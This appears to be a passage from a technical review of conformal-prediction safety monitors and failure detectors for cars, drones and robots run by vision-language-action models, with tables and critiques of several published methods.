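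Lin and colleagues tested the monitor on two simulated cars. The smaller car drove through a square of corridors 1.5 m wide and had to stay more than 0.3 m from the walls. Its controller steered using 21 laser distance readings, some of which were missing or noisy in the tests. The larger car drove on a two-lane track with up to five other vehicles, whereas the training runs had only one. In the table, recall is the share of violations that the monitor predicted, or one minus the miss rate. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct. The target error rate was 10 percent, and each figure is the average of 10 trials.

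| Condition | Measure | No margin | Fixed margin | Adaptive margin | Adaptive margin and new predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small car, 5 readings missing | Recall | 48% | 56% | 56% | 94% |
| | Precision | 100% | 85% | 92% | 76% |
| Small car, strongest noise | Recall | 79% | 90% | 96% | 98% |
| | Precision | 97% | 79% | 61% | 79% |
| Larger car, up to 5 other vehicles | Recall | 82% | 90% | 97% | 98% |
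| | Precision | 71% | 67% | 54% | 59% |

With noisy readings, the two parts worked as intended. The adaptive margin raised recall but also caused more false alarms, many of which the new predictors removed. With five readings missing, the adaptive margin caught no more violations than the fixed one, and nearly all of the improvement came from the new predictors. They also warned earlier, an average of 4.75 steps before the violation instead of 3.11. Precision fell in this case, and on the track about two in five alarms were still false.

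The full monitor's recall of 94 to 98 percent is an experimental result that no theorem guarantees. The adaptive guarantee applies to all steps together, not to violations alone, and with the step size used in the tests it allows an error rate of up to 20.5 percent over 200 steps. The published algorithm also compares each prediction error with the margin in force five steps later, once the outcome is known, instead of the margin used to decide whether to raise the alarm. When conditions change suddenly, the later margin may already have grown, so the recorded error rate can be lower than the error rate of the margins used for the alarms.

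The tests also show how large shifts can be in practice. On the track with up to five other vehicles, the estimated total variation distance was 0.454. A shift of that size could have reduced the coverage of a fixed margin with a 90 percent target by up to 45 percentage points, and the actual drop was 26. Even in new runs under the original conditions, the distances for the two cars were 0.142 and 0.159. Both exceed the target error rate of 0.1, so the method of Zhao and colleagues could not have been applied with any valid ε.

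Improvements also count as shift under total variation distance. With the strongest noise, the new predictors almost halved the average error in the small car's predicted path, but the distance rose from 0.243 to 0.321. Lin and colleagues tested the corrected margin with a smaller ε and report that, without new predictors, it covered only 36 to 41 percent of the small car's outcomes, compared with 72 to 92 percent for the ordinary margin. The corrected margin uses a higher-ranked error from the same calibration set, so it can't have lower coverage on the same data. The comparison therefore probably contains a mistake and provides little evidence about the corrected method.

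Lin and colleagues assume that the monitor has error-free information about the map, the obstacles and the car's state, which limits its practical use. Missing or noisy laser readings affected only the controller, while the monitor still received the car's exact position. On a real car, a damaged scanner could cause errors in both.

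## Learning the unsafe region from examples that people flag

Some safety requirements are easy to recognise but hard to write down. A surgeon may see that a robot is handling soft tissue too roughly, yet have no formula for "too roughly". People also differ in how fast they will let a drone fly near them. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) replaces the written rule with a person who watches runs, usually in a simulator, and stops each one when it becomes unsafe. The robot later raises an alarm when it comes close to a state in which the person stopped an earlier run.

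*Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (2018) had already used a supervisor's interventions to reconstruct which states the supervisor considers safe. Feldman and colleagues add a limit on the miss rate. They obtain it from unsafe examples alone, as Luo and colleagues did for their driver warning system. That system needed a safety score defined in advance, but Feldman and colleagues also derive the score from the flagged examples.

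### A region around the flagged states

The last state of each stopped run goes into the calibration set. If there are K of these flagged states, the score of a new state x is its distance to the nearest one:

s(x) = min d(xᵢ, x) for i from 1 to K.

A low score s(x) means danger, and the alarm sounds if the score is at most a threshold r. To find r, the method calculates the distance from each of the K flagged states to its nearest neighbour among the others, then applies the rank rule to these distances.

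Suppose a person stops the warehouse robot four times in a corridor, at 1.0, 1.3, 2.0 and 3.5 m from the door. The distances to the nearest other flagged state are 0.3, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.5 m. With α = 0.4 the rank is 3, so r is the third-smallest distance, 0.7 m, and the alarm covers the stretches from 0.3 to 2.7 m and from 2.8 to 4.2 m. With α = 0.2 the rank is 4, and r grows to 1.5 m around all four states because the one at 3.5 m is far from the others.

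The method uses every flagged state twice, once to define the score and once to calibrate it. Full conformal prediction allows this, unlike split conformal prediction, and here it needs no retraining. If the new state x takes the place of flagged state xᵢ in the set, the score of xᵢ is the smaller of its old nearest-neighbour distance and its distance to x. If x is a new unsafe state of the same kind as the others, these K scores and the score of x are exchangeable. The score of x is therefore at most the k-th smallest of the others with probability at least k/(K+1). The old distances are never smaller than these K scores, so using them instead can only raise the threshold and make a miss less likely. They also don't depend on x, so the team can calculate r once, before the robot starts.

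The region also isn't much larger than necessary. With an ordinary distance and no coincidental ties, it contains at most (k+1)/(K+1) of future unsafe states on average. The 1 added to k allows for pairs of states that are each other's nearest neighbours, such as those at 1.0 and 1.3 m. With 25 flagged states and α = 0.2, the region contains, on average over possible calibration sets, between 80.8 and 84.6 percent of future unsafe states. Holding back 10 of the 25 for calibration would raise the lowest miss rate that can be targeted from 3.8 to 9.1 percent.

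Safe runs can reduce false alarms. A second version of the score subtracts the distance to the nearest safe state from the distance to the nearest flagged one. With squared distances, the alarm condition for a flagged state xᵢ and a safe state yⱼ is

‖x − xᵢ‖² − ‖x − yⱼ‖² ≤ r.

The ‖x‖² terms cancel, so the boundary is flat. The region is therefore a collection of flat-sided shapes, one around each flagged state, which a planner can treat as obstacles.

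The guarantee extends from single states to whole runs, even though successive states of a run depend on each other. An unsafe run ends at its first unsafe state, so an unsafe run without any alarm had no alarm at that last state, which happens with probability at most α. If a share β of all runs becomes unsafe, at most a share αβ becomes unsafe without an alarm. However, an alarm at the last state still counts as a success. To get an earlier warning, the labeller has to stop runs early or mark a state from several steps before the failure.

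### Drones among pillars and a gate

In the first test, a simulated quadrotor flew towards the middle of a room with four pillars that its controller didn't know about. It crashed in 52 percent of runs. A program stopped the runs at the moment of collision, so this test involved no human judgement. Feldman and colleagues built the unsafe region from 25 crashes with α = 0.2, which should keep crashes without an alarm to about 10 percent of runs. None of 50 new flights crashed when they stopped each one at the first alarm.

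They also repeated the data collection 20 times, with 500 test flights each time, and the guarantee on missed alarms held on average at every target. They show false alarm rates only as curves, but the ranking of the methods is clear. The score that used both flagged and safe states caused fewer false alarms than the score that used only distance to flagged states. An alarm based only on distance from safe states did badly, because a new starting point could be far from every recorded run without being dangerous. Among standard classifiers calibrated on 10 held-out crashes, only a random forest (a group of decision trees) with extra weight on the rare class did about as well.

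A second drone flew through a gate using camera images. One of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights and stopped 45 that seemed likely to miss the gate. Each image contained 7,500 numbers, and distances between raw images are a poor guide to danger because a small change in lighting can alter every pixel. The team therefore compressed each image into a shorter list of numbers, called a latent representation, and measured distances between these lists. They fitted the compression to safe flights only, so that the flagged images stayed exchangeable with new ones.

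In each of 20 random splits, the team used 30 flagged and 100 safe flights to build the monitor and the rest to test it. The average miss rate stayed below the target with all four kinds of compression. Principal component analysis and a nonlinear version of it caused fewer false alarms than either a neural network trained on the same flights or CLIP, a large network trained beforehand on other images. The simpler methods probably had an advantage because there were so few flights. The check took between 0.4 and 24 milliseconds per image, which is fast enough to use.

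The monitor can also display a continuous risk value, the conformal p-value, which is the smallest α at which the alarm would not go off. This value rose when a drone started to fly too high above the gate. A value of 0.3 means that roughly 30 percent of truly unsafe states would look at least as safe as the current one, not that there is a 30 percent chance of failure.

### When the robot heeds the warning

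If the robot is forbidden from entering the region, which is the obvious way to use it, the alarm will miss all of the robot's remaining failures. The region was learned from flagged states, which show where the original controller fails. A controller that never enters the region will fail only outside it, where the alarm does not go off.

Feldman and colleagues instead leave the original controller unchanged until its 20-step plan enters the unsafe region. A backup controller then steers towards the nearest recorded safe run and treats the region as an obstacle. The original controller resumes when the drone is close to the safe run and the predicted danger has passed, or after a time limit. Until the first alarm, the drone behaves exactly as it did during calibration, so the guarantee on misses still applies.

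The table compares the options in the room with pillars, with 25 recorded crashes, α = 0.1 and 50 runs each.

| Controller | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| Original | 52% |
| Backup controller after an alarm | 14% |
| Original, forbidden to enter the region | 32% |
| Original, with a smaller penalty for entering | 30% |
| Switch to a learned recovery controller when predicted risk is high | 50% |

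The two constrained controllers often hit the corners of the pillars. The recovery controller crashed even though it kept its predicted risk low, probably because it chose actions for which the risk network had no data. The method behind it normally trains on several hundred failures and then improves through further practice, so learning from only 25 crashes was a hard test for it.

If crashes happened only when the alarm failed, the backup controller would crash in at most about 5 percent of runs. In this example it crashed in 14 percent, although the average over 20 repeated data collections was close to the predicted rate. No theorem covers what happens after an alarm. The backup controller needs a recorded safe run close enough to reach, and a team with few safe runs may not have one.

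The final test used a real quadrotor. One of the researchers watched 100 simulated flights through a copy of the room and stopped 52 of them because the drone flew too low over a table or tried to go under it, passed through a ladder, or came too close to a gate. To limit unsafe flights that raised no alarm to 5 percent of all flights, the team divided 0.05 by 0.52, the fraction of flights stopped, and set α to 0.096.

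The drone then made 30 real flights, five for each of six combinations of start and goal. Videos on the project page for *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* show it climbing higher over the table after a warning, flying around the ladder, and passing the gate without getting stuck. On one route there was no warning and the original controller flew the whole way. In one flight the risk value jumped as the drone headed for the middle of the ladder, and the drone then moved aside. These changes in behaviour are encouraging, but Feldman and colleagues don't report how many of the 30 flights the labeller would have stopped.

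### Warning a test pilot in time

Test pilots fly sharp manoeuvres in aircraft whose exact behaviour is still unknown, partly to measure that behaviour. They need an alarm before a failure happens, so *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* adds a forecast to the nearest-neighbour method.

The simulated aircraft's state x consists of its sideslip angle (how far the nose points away from the direction of flight), its roll rate and its yaw rate. The state changes according to ẋ = Ax + Bu, where u contains the angles of the ailerons and the rudder. The matrices A and B describe the aircraft, and their values are drawn at random from a known range for each simulated flight. The pilot commands the rudder one way for a second, then the other way for a second. The limit on sideways acceleration is again half a g.

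The monitor uses a linear model to predict six readings a quarter of a second ahead from the last three sets of those readings, recorded 0.05 seconds apart. A nearest-neighbour classifier compares this prediction with predictions from earlier safe and unsafe flights. Conformal calibration then sets the alarm threshold using the same leave-one-out distances as before. For each unsafe flight, the calibration uses the readings from a quarter of a second before the failure, so an alarm that comes any later counts as a miss.

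The researchers built the monitor 10 times, each time from a different set of 50 unsafe flights, and tested each version on 500 new flights. The average miss rate stayed within the target. Without the forecast, the same classifier raised more false alarms, and replacing the forecast with principal component analysis didn't fix this. That analysis keeps whatever varies most in the recent readings, which may not be what matters a moment later.

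Of the two simple scores compared earlier, the current acceleration raised more false alarms than the full monitor, and the predicted acceleration raised fewer. The predicted acceleration uses the half-g rule directly, while the nearest-neighbour classifier has to infer it from examples, so a team that can write the rule down should use it. The study doesn't test the harder case the method is meant for, because a formula rather than a pilot labelled every flight.

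A quarter-second warning gives a pilot about the time a person needs to react to a simple signal, so the pilot might only begin to move the controls as the aircraft reaches the limit. A longer warning would need a longer forecast and would probably cause more false alarms. The guarantee also assumes that the real aircraft resembles a random draw from the simulated range, which flight tests are partly meant to check.

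### People who flag different things

Feldman and colleagues used a single labeller in each test with human judgement, so their results don't show what happens when people disagree. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) showed 27 people the same recordings of a simulated robot exploring tunnels and asked them to step in when it got into difficulty. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than people with more experience, who gave the robot longer to free itself. Only five participants were experienced, but the difference matters because Feldman and colleagues' method learns from the exact moment a person flags.

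People agree less about that moment than about whether a failure occurred at all. For *RoboGaze* (2026), two annotators independently marked failures in each of 914 robot video clips. Agreement on whether a clip contained a failure was 0.74 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When both marked the same failure, the time spans they chose overlapped by 61 percent on average, and by 50 percent in clips longer than 80 seconds.

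Late flags are harder to detect than disagreement between labellers. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) models a distracted supervisor as one who reacts only to critical errors or not at all. If such a person labels the runs, the flagged states will be close to the accident, and an alarm trained on them will also be late. The measured miss rate can still meet its target, because the guarantee covers only the states this labeller would flag. Training labellers can reduce inconsistency. In a study of driving safety, *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026), labellers judged ambiguous cases consistently only after they saw worked examples of the intended level of caution.

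When two people flag examples, Feldman and colleagues suggest building a region from each person's flags and checking how many of the other person's flags it contains. If both regions reach the target, the team can pool the data. If not, it can keep both regions and sound the alarm when the robot enters either one. This satisfies both people but causes at least as many false alarms as the more cautious region alone. With separate regions, each person must supply enough flags for the rank rule. Pooling flags from people who disagree could hide a large difference, since an average miss rate of 10 percent might be 2 percent for one person and 18 percent for the other.

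People may flag some examples by mistake. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) studies the reverse problem, where a few abnormal cases have slipped into a set of normal ones. That test is meant to limit false alarms, and the contamination usually made them rarer than intended, because the abnormal cases had extreme scores and raised the threshold. Here the test limits misses instead, so scattered mistaken flags should lead to fewer misses and more false alarms.

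Repeated mistakes can have the opposite effect. Suppose a labeller flags 20 real hazards and also stops ten runs at the same harmless reflection. Those ten states lie close together, so their distances are the ten smallest. At α = 0.1, the rule picks the 28th smallest of the 30 distances, which is the 18th smallest of the 20 that belong to real hazards. The guaranteed coverage of real hazards falls from 19/21 (90.5 percent) to 18/21 (85.7 percent).

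Bashari and colleagues recommend rechecking the most suspicious cases by hand and removing only those that prove wrong. Deleting every suspicious case would also remove genuine ones and distort the threshold. For a robot, isolated flags are worth rechecking first, because a single isolated flag can enlarge the unsafe region around all the other flags.

### What counts as close

As with any score, the miss guarantee holds even with a poor distance, but the alarm can become useless. The drone's state has nine numbers, for position, orientation and velocity. Plain Euclidean distance gives equal weight to differences of one metre, one metre per second and one radian (about 57 degrees), which has no justification in terms of safety. Leaving out velocity would make the region less sensitive to changes in speed, but the alarm could not then tell a slow pass over the table from a fast one.

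Learned distances have similar problems. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets a user describe a new hazard to a robot arm with a single image, such as one showing objects pushed into a part of the table that should stay clear. A safety filter then keeps the arm away from states that resemble the image. The raw output of the arm's latent world model measured resemblance poorly, so the team trained another small network to bring out the features relevant to failure.

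Agrawal and colleagues calibrate the similarity threshold on pairs of images labelled as showing similar failures, so at least 1−α of new pairs of this kind should pass it. But the filter applies the threshold to a learned estimate of how close the arm will come to the failure. The conformal guarantee doesn't cover errors in that estimate, which the team assumes are small.

### Hazards that nobody flagged

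A nearest-neighbour alarm does not sound in a dangerous state that is far from every flagged one. Feldman and colleagues tested this by changing the side of the room from which the drone started, which changed the pillars it tended to hit. They used 25 recorded crashes and a target miss rate of 5 percent. The miss rate stayed near the target when a quarter or half of the recorded flights had started on one side, however often the drone later started there. When no recorded flights had started on that side, the miss rate rose sharply as later starts from there became more common.

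Their theorem limits the loss of coverage to

K/(K+1) × (2d − d²),

where d is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of unsafe states. (The inequality in the published theorem points the wrong way, but the proof supports this limit.) If half of the new crashes are of an unseen kind, d is 0.5 and the formula allows a miss rate of up to 77 percent. The simpler argument for independent cases, under which coverage falls by at most d, gives a tighter limit of 55 percent.

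The alarm can miss a rare hazard even when conditions stay the same. If one kind of failure accounts for 2 percent of all failures, there is a 60 percent chance that none of 25 flagged runs includes it. The alarm could then miss that failure every time and still meet a 5 percent target, even if it was the only kind that could injure someone.

The region in the drone tests with known positions is also specific to one room. It marks the space around a particular table, so it becomes wrong if someone moves the table. Feldman and colleagues suggest measuring distance from the drone's own viewpoint, using camera images or the shapes of nearby objects, so that flags from one table could also apply to flying under another.

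## Detecting failures of robots run by vision-language-action models

An unsafe region learned in one room doesn't help much when a robot gets a new instruction every few minutes. Such robots increasingly run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that maps camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the mushroom on the plate", to robot motions. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) reports that VLAs succeed in up to 80 to 90 percent of attempts at tasks from their training data but only 30 to 60 percent at new ones. One VLA handles too many tasks for a team to collect failures for each in advance, so Gu and colleagues trained a single failure detector on several tasks and tested it on others.

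### A failure score from inside the model

A VLA processes images and words in many layers, and the activations of the last layer, a long list of numbers, determine the next motion. Gu and colleagues plotted these activations for a VLA called π0-FAST on LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated household tasks. When the robot was failing, the activations fell in the same part of the plot whatever the task. In one run, they moved into this part only after the robot dropped a pot. But for another model, OpenVLA, the activations during failures formed many small clusters, and a plot for a real robot arm showed no clear separation between success and failure.

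SAFE feeds the activations to a small network that outputs a failure score at every step. In one version, the score is a running sum of numbers between 0 and 1, one per step. Another uses an LSTM, which takes the whole run so far into account. Both are trained with one label per run, so every step of a failed run counts as failing, including the steps before anything went wrong.

Gu and colleagues measured how well the score separates failed runs from successful ones using the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random failed run scores higher than a random successful one. Guessing gives 50 percent. On unseen tasks, the two versions of their detector averaged 78.0 and 77.0 percent over four simulated test settings. The best alternative, which compares activations with stored ones, averaged 73.9 percent. On the real arm, no detector got above 64 percent on unseen tasks.

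In the simulated tests, LIBERO ends a run as soon as the robot succeeds but lets a failing run continue to the time limit, so a detector that only counted steps would have appeared to identify failures perfectly. Gu and colleagues prevented this by cutting all runs of a task to the length of the shortest one.

### A threshold drawn around successful runs

A score that adds up over time also rises in a successful run. A constant threshold would be too high at the start or too low at the end. Functional conformal prediction solves this by treating the whole curve of scores as one case. From one group of successful runs, the team computes the mean score μₜ and the typical spread wₜ at each step t. Each of K further successful runs then gets a single nonconformity score, its largest excess over the mean:

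D = max (sₜ − μₜ)/wₜ over all steps t.

Applying the rank rule to the K values of D gives a multiplier q, and the alarm threshold at step t is μₜ + q·wₜ. The pedestrian planners used the same method to get one multiplier for a whole path.

Suppose successful runs have an average score of 2 with a spread of 0.5 at step 10, and an average of 15 with a spread of 3 at step 100. If q is 2, the thresholds are 3 at step 10 and 21 at step 100. A score of 5 therefore raises an alarm at step 10 but not at step 100.

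If a new successful run is exchangeable with the K recorded ones, it stays below the threshold at every step with probability at least 1−α, so the probability of a false alarm during the run is at most α. With α = 0.05, the minimum is again 19 successful calibration runs.

The calculation uses no failed runs, so it can't limit the miss rate. If failed runs had the same distribution of scores as successful ones, an alarm set at α = 0.05 would miss about 95 percent of failures, and the guarantee on false alarms would still hold. Calibrating on unsafe examples, as the driver warning system does, limits the miss rate but not the false alarm rate.

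Even the false alarm limit depends on the tasks being familiar. Gu and colleagues calibrated on seen tasks and tested on unseen ones in five settings. The false alarm rate stayed close to its target in two of them and exceeded it in the other three. They also used the calibration runs to choose the network's settings, which slightly weakens the guarantee even for seen tasks.

### Training on the period before a failure

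An alarm is most useful before the robot fails. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) present VLA-TuG, a detector built to give this early warning. It resembles the LSTM version of SAFE but learns from different labels. They label every step up to the moment of failure as failing and exclude all later steps from training. They reason that activations recorded after a mistake teach the network to recognise runs that have already failed rather than runs that are about to fail.

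These labels require a failure time for each failed run. Podolinsky and colleagues used Google's Gemini model to mark the earliest point in each video at which the mistake became apparent or a human operator would have taken over. This cost about one cent per failed run.

They tested the detector mainly on GR00T, a VLA from NVIDIA, in 218 simulated tasks from the LIBERO-X benchmark. They held out single tasks, new combinations of familiar elements, or whole skills such as pushing a button. The table gives the share of failures detected at or before the failure time, averaged over false alarm rates from 0 to 40 percent. A detector that raised alarms equally often in failed and successful runs would get at most 20 percent.

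| Unseen part | VLA-TuG | Same network, all steps of failed runs labelled as failing | SAFE, LSTM version | SAFE, adding version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tasks | 40.2% | 38.4% | 40.4% | 42.3% |
| Combinations | 47.0% | 31.3% | 41.2% | 46.2% |
| Skills | 39.0% | 21.6% | 30.1% | 23.5% |
| Tasks on a real arm | 25.8% | – | 25.1% | 20.2% |

The new labels helped most when the tested skill was entirely new and made little difference for single new tasks. On the real arm, every detector was close to the 20 percent mark. When Podolinsky and colleagues moved all failure times one second later to allow for labelling errors, the LSTM version of SAFE overtook VLA-TuG on the real arm.

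VLA-TuG did much better on new runs of seen tasks, with about 67 to 68 percent in all three simulated groups. One possible reason is that the labels mark a failed run as failing from its first step, before anything has gone wrong. The network may therefore partly learn which tasks usually fail, and that knowledge doesn't transfer to new tasks.

An alarm in the same step as the failure also counts as early. In this simulator, the VLA plans eight motions at a time and a step lasts 0.4 seconds, so an alarm counted as early may leave almost no time to react. The detector adds only 0.12 milliseconds per step on a graphics processor, or about 0.9 milliseconds on an ordinary one.

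VLA-TuG also predicts the kind of failure, such as a missed grasp or the wrong object, to help choose a response. On unseen simulated tasks, the three kinds it ranked most likely included the right one in 56 to 60 percent of cases, with every kind weighted equally, compared with 39 to 43 percent for always naming the most common kinds. In one demonstration, the robot paused after an alarm, moved its gripper towards the correct compartment of a dish rack and completed the task. Podolinsky and colleagues didn't measure how often such corrections worked.

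### Certifying false alarms and early detection together

Raising the alarm threshold reduces both false alarms and early detection of failures. If the scores of failed and successful runs overlap too much, no threshold can keep false alarms below the set limit and still detect the required share of failures early. VLA-TuG uses Learn-then-Test, a procedure by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, to check whether any threshold meets both targets.

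The procedure tests 181 candidate thresholds and assumes that each breaks at least one target unless the calibration runs provide strong evidence otherwise. For example, the false alarm target might be 20 percent, with 80 successful calibration runs. If a threshold's true false alarm rate were exactly 20 percent, the binomial distribution would give a 0.18 percent chance of six or fewer false alarms and a 0.53 percent chance of seven or fewer. A second calculation does the same for failed runs without an early alarm. The procedure accepts a threshold only if the chances from both calculations are small enough.

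This probability must be smaller when more thresholds are tested, because a bad threshold is then more likely to pass by chance. Podolinsky and colleagues allow a 10 percent chance that at least one accepted threshold misses a target. They divide this equally among 40 starting points on the list, 0.25 percent each. From each starting point, the procedure tests thresholds in order and stops at the first one it can't accept, so the 0.25 percent doesn't have to be divided further. It then picks the accepted threshold with the most early detections in the calibration set. If it accepts none, it abstains.

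With 90 percent confidence, the chosen threshold then meets both targets on new runs of the same kind. Like calibration-conditional coverage, this guarantee applies to the specific threshold the team uses.

In the example, the procedure allows six false alarms among the 80 runs. The plain rank rule would leave 15 of the 80 above the threshold. A team that wanted only the false alarm limit, also with 90 percent confidence, could use the Beta distribution to set the threshold and allow ten. Searching for a threshold that meets two targets therefore reduces the number of false alarms allowed from ten to six. At a 10 percent target, Learn-then-Test allows only one false alarm in 80 runs.

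Abstention can result from a poor score or from too little data. The real arm had only 12 to 14 successful calibration runs for each test. If the true false-alarm rate were 20 percent, there would still be a 4.4 percent chance of seeing no false alarms in 14 runs, far above the 0.25 percent limit. Even a detector that raised no false alarms would need at least 27 successful runs to meet that limit.

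### Fourteen calibration tests

Podolinsky and colleagues calibrated VLA-TuG in 14 runs of the LIBERO-X experiment. Three runs held out single tasks, three held out combinations, and each of the other eight held out a different skill. Each calibration set had 66 to 90 successful episodes and 92 to 120 failed ones. The researchers compared Learn-then-Test with functional conformal prediction and with a simpler conformal method, which sets a constant threshold by ranking the highest score from each successful episode.

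On seen tasks, every certified threshold that Learn-then-Test found met both targets. The maximum-score threshold met its false alarm target in 57 to 71 percent of runs, and the functional threshold in 50 to 79 percent. The table gives the number of runs in which each threshold met that target.

| False alarm target | Early detection target | Runs certified | Certified, unseen tasks | Maximum score, seen tasks | Maximum score, unseen tasks | Functional, unseen tasks |
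|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none certified | 0 of 14 | – | 8 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 8 of 14 | 2 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 5 of 7 | 8 of 14 | 3 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 14 | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 8 of 14 | 0 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| 40% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 6 of 10 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
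| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 4 of 10 | 10 of 14 | 0 of 14 | 0 of 14 |

For targets from 15 to 50 percent, the method abstained from certifying a threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs. In 40 to 86 percent of the remaining runs, the certified threshold met its target on unseen tasks. The maximum-score threshold met these targets in at most 21 percent of runs.

The comparison makes Learn-then-Test look better than it is in several ways. The maximum-score method guarantees only that the false alarm rate meets the target on average over calibration sets. The rate for an individual threshold should therefore exceed the target a little less than half of the time, which is roughly what happened on seen tasks. At the 20 percent target, the method's average false alarm rate on those tasks was 19.2 percent, so the guarantee held.

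The certified thresholds held more often largely because they were stricter. Both methods set a constant threshold on the same score, and a team can make the maximum-score method stricter by lowering its target.

| Threshold | False alarms, seen tasks | False alarms, unseen tasks | Early detection, seen tasks | Early detection, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum score, 20% target (14 runs) | 19.2% | 37.2% | 72.9% | 61.8% |
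| Maximum score, 10% target (14 runs) | 9.3% | 15.6% | 53.4% | 35.3% |
| Certified, 20% target (7 runs) | 10.4% | 15.5% | 58.1% | 37.0% |

A maximum-score threshold with a 10 percent target performs almost the same as a threshold certified by Learn-then-Test with a 20 percent target. Learn-then-Test therefore provides a principled way to choose a safety margin but doesn't make the detector more robust to new tasks. In this case, the margin happened to offset much of the increase in false alarms.

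The percentages also cover different sets of runs. Learn-then-Test set no threshold in up to half of the runs, probably including those with the worst scores, while the conformal methods had to set one in all 14. At the 20 percent target, Learn-then-Test produced a certified threshold that held on unseen tasks in 5 of the 14 runs, compared with 3 of 14 for the maximum score.

Numbers this small support few firm conclusions. Seven successes out of seven are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 65 percent, and six out of seven with anything from 42 to over 99 percent. The three runs with held-out single tasks also shared one set of unseen tasks, and the three with held-out combinations shared another, so the 14 runs contain only ten different unseen sets. Podolinsky and colleagues themselves describe the shares as trends. The rise in false alarms on unseen tasks is much clearer,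 because it appeared with all three methods at every target that allowed a comparison.

The best reason to use Learn-then-Test is probably that it can abstain, whereas calibrating a threshold only on successful runs won't reveal when the detector misses most failures.

### How often an alarm is right

The conformal band limits how often successful runs raise an alarm. A person who receives an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be correct, which also depends on how often the robot fails. Gu and colleagues confuse these two probabilities when they write that, if a score leaves the band, one can declare a failure "with nominal confidence 1−α".

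If a share π of runs fail, the detector catches a share d of them, and it sounds in a share f of successful runs, Bayes' rule gives

P(failure | alarm) = πd / (πd + (1−π)f).

The table applies this to a detector that catches 70 percent of failures and has a false alarm rate of 20 percent.

| Runs that fail | Correct alarms per 1,000 runs | False alarms per 1,000 runs | Chance that an alarm is right |
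|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 350 | 100 | 78% |
| 20% | 140 | 160 | 47% |
| 1% | 7 | 198 | 3% |

The detector is the same in every row, but as a VLA improves and fails less often, a smaller share of the alarms will be right. For half of all alarms to be right at a failure rate of 1 percent, the false alarm rate must fall to about 0.7 percent without any loss of detection. Under the plain rank rule, that requires at least 141 successful calibration runs and a score that separates successful runs from failed ones far better than current scores do.

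Because Learn-then-Test limits both error rates, Podolinsky and colleagues can use their two targets to calculate a guaranteed minimum for the share of alarms that are correct. This minimum ranged from 58 to 71 percent, depending on the targets. It held in every certified run on seen tasks and in 70 to 100 percent of certified runs on unseen tasks. But the minimum also depends on how often the robot fails, and about 58 percent of their LIBERO-X episodes were failures. For a robot that fails in one run out of 20, targets of 20 percent false alarms and 35 percent early detection would guarantee a minimum of about 8 percent, compared with 71 percent in their experiments.

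### Other designs from 2026

Several other detectors appeared in 2026. They differ mainly in what they measure and in whether they need examples of failure.

| Detector | What it measures | Needs failed runs for training | Threshold | Time added per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | VLA activations | yes | varies over the run | under 1 ms |
| VLA-TuG | VLA activations | yes, with failure times | constant, certified for both error rates | 0.12 ms |
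| SAFECAST | VLA activations | yes, including altered scenes | varies over the run | – |
| FailureSpot | VLA activations | yes, some with failure times | varies over the run | 0.03 ms |
| VLA-FAIL | VLA activations and planned motions | no | two constants | 1 to 3 ms |
| Robot-WATCHDOG | positions of objects | no | varies over the run, approximate level | – |
| Tri-Info | spread and predictability of actions | yes, but not from the new robot | varies over the run | – |

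The most direct way to handle unfamiliar conditions is to include them in the data. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati et al., 2026) added distracting objects to scenes, reworded instructions, reran the VLA, and used these runs for both training and calibration. It then compared the result with ordinary SAFE under stronger changes, such as new objects and lighting, using the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Averaged over many values of α, the score rose from 0.75 with ordinary SAFE to 0.81 on a real arm controlled by π0-FAST, and from 0.41 to 0.54 on one controlled by π0.

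The result for π0 is less impressive than it looks, because failures were so common in that test that an alarm that always sounded would have scored 0.73. The new method did beat constant alarms on the real arm with π0-FAST and in both simulated tests. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that adding altered runs doesn't restore exchangeability when the robot meets other kinds of change.

Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) object in *FailureSpot* that SAFE labels the normal beginning of a failed run as failure. Their detector first learns from rough automatic labels based on the planned motions. A VLA usually plans several motions ahead, carries out the first few and plans again, so sudden disagreement between successive plans can be a sign of trouble. Unusually large motions are another sign. People then mark the exact start of failure in the most uncertain runs, about 15 percent of the runs from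 the seen tasks.

On seven unseen tasks, the best version identified π0's failing steps with an area under the ROC curve of 90.5 percent, compared with 76.6 percent for SAFE. For OpenVLA, which plans only one motion at a time, the areas were 66.5 percent for the best version and 67.7 percent for SAFE. The accuracy came mostly from the human labels. With the automatic labels alone, the areas for π0 were only 31 to 42 percent, worse than guessing, perhaps because π0 often fails by steadily repeating the same unsuccessful grasp.

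Ma and colleagues label the steps after a failure starts as failing, while Podolinsky and colleagues label the steps before it starts. Each choice worked in its own group's tests because Ma and colleagues also count recognising failures already under way, whereas Podolinsky and colleagues credit VLA-TuG only for alarms that come in time. FailureSpot had no public code, so Podolinsky and colleagues rebuilt it from its description, and their version may differ from the original. When they tested it on LIBERO-X, its early detection on unseen tasks was only 20 to 26 percent. They also measured the 0.03 milliseconds in the table.

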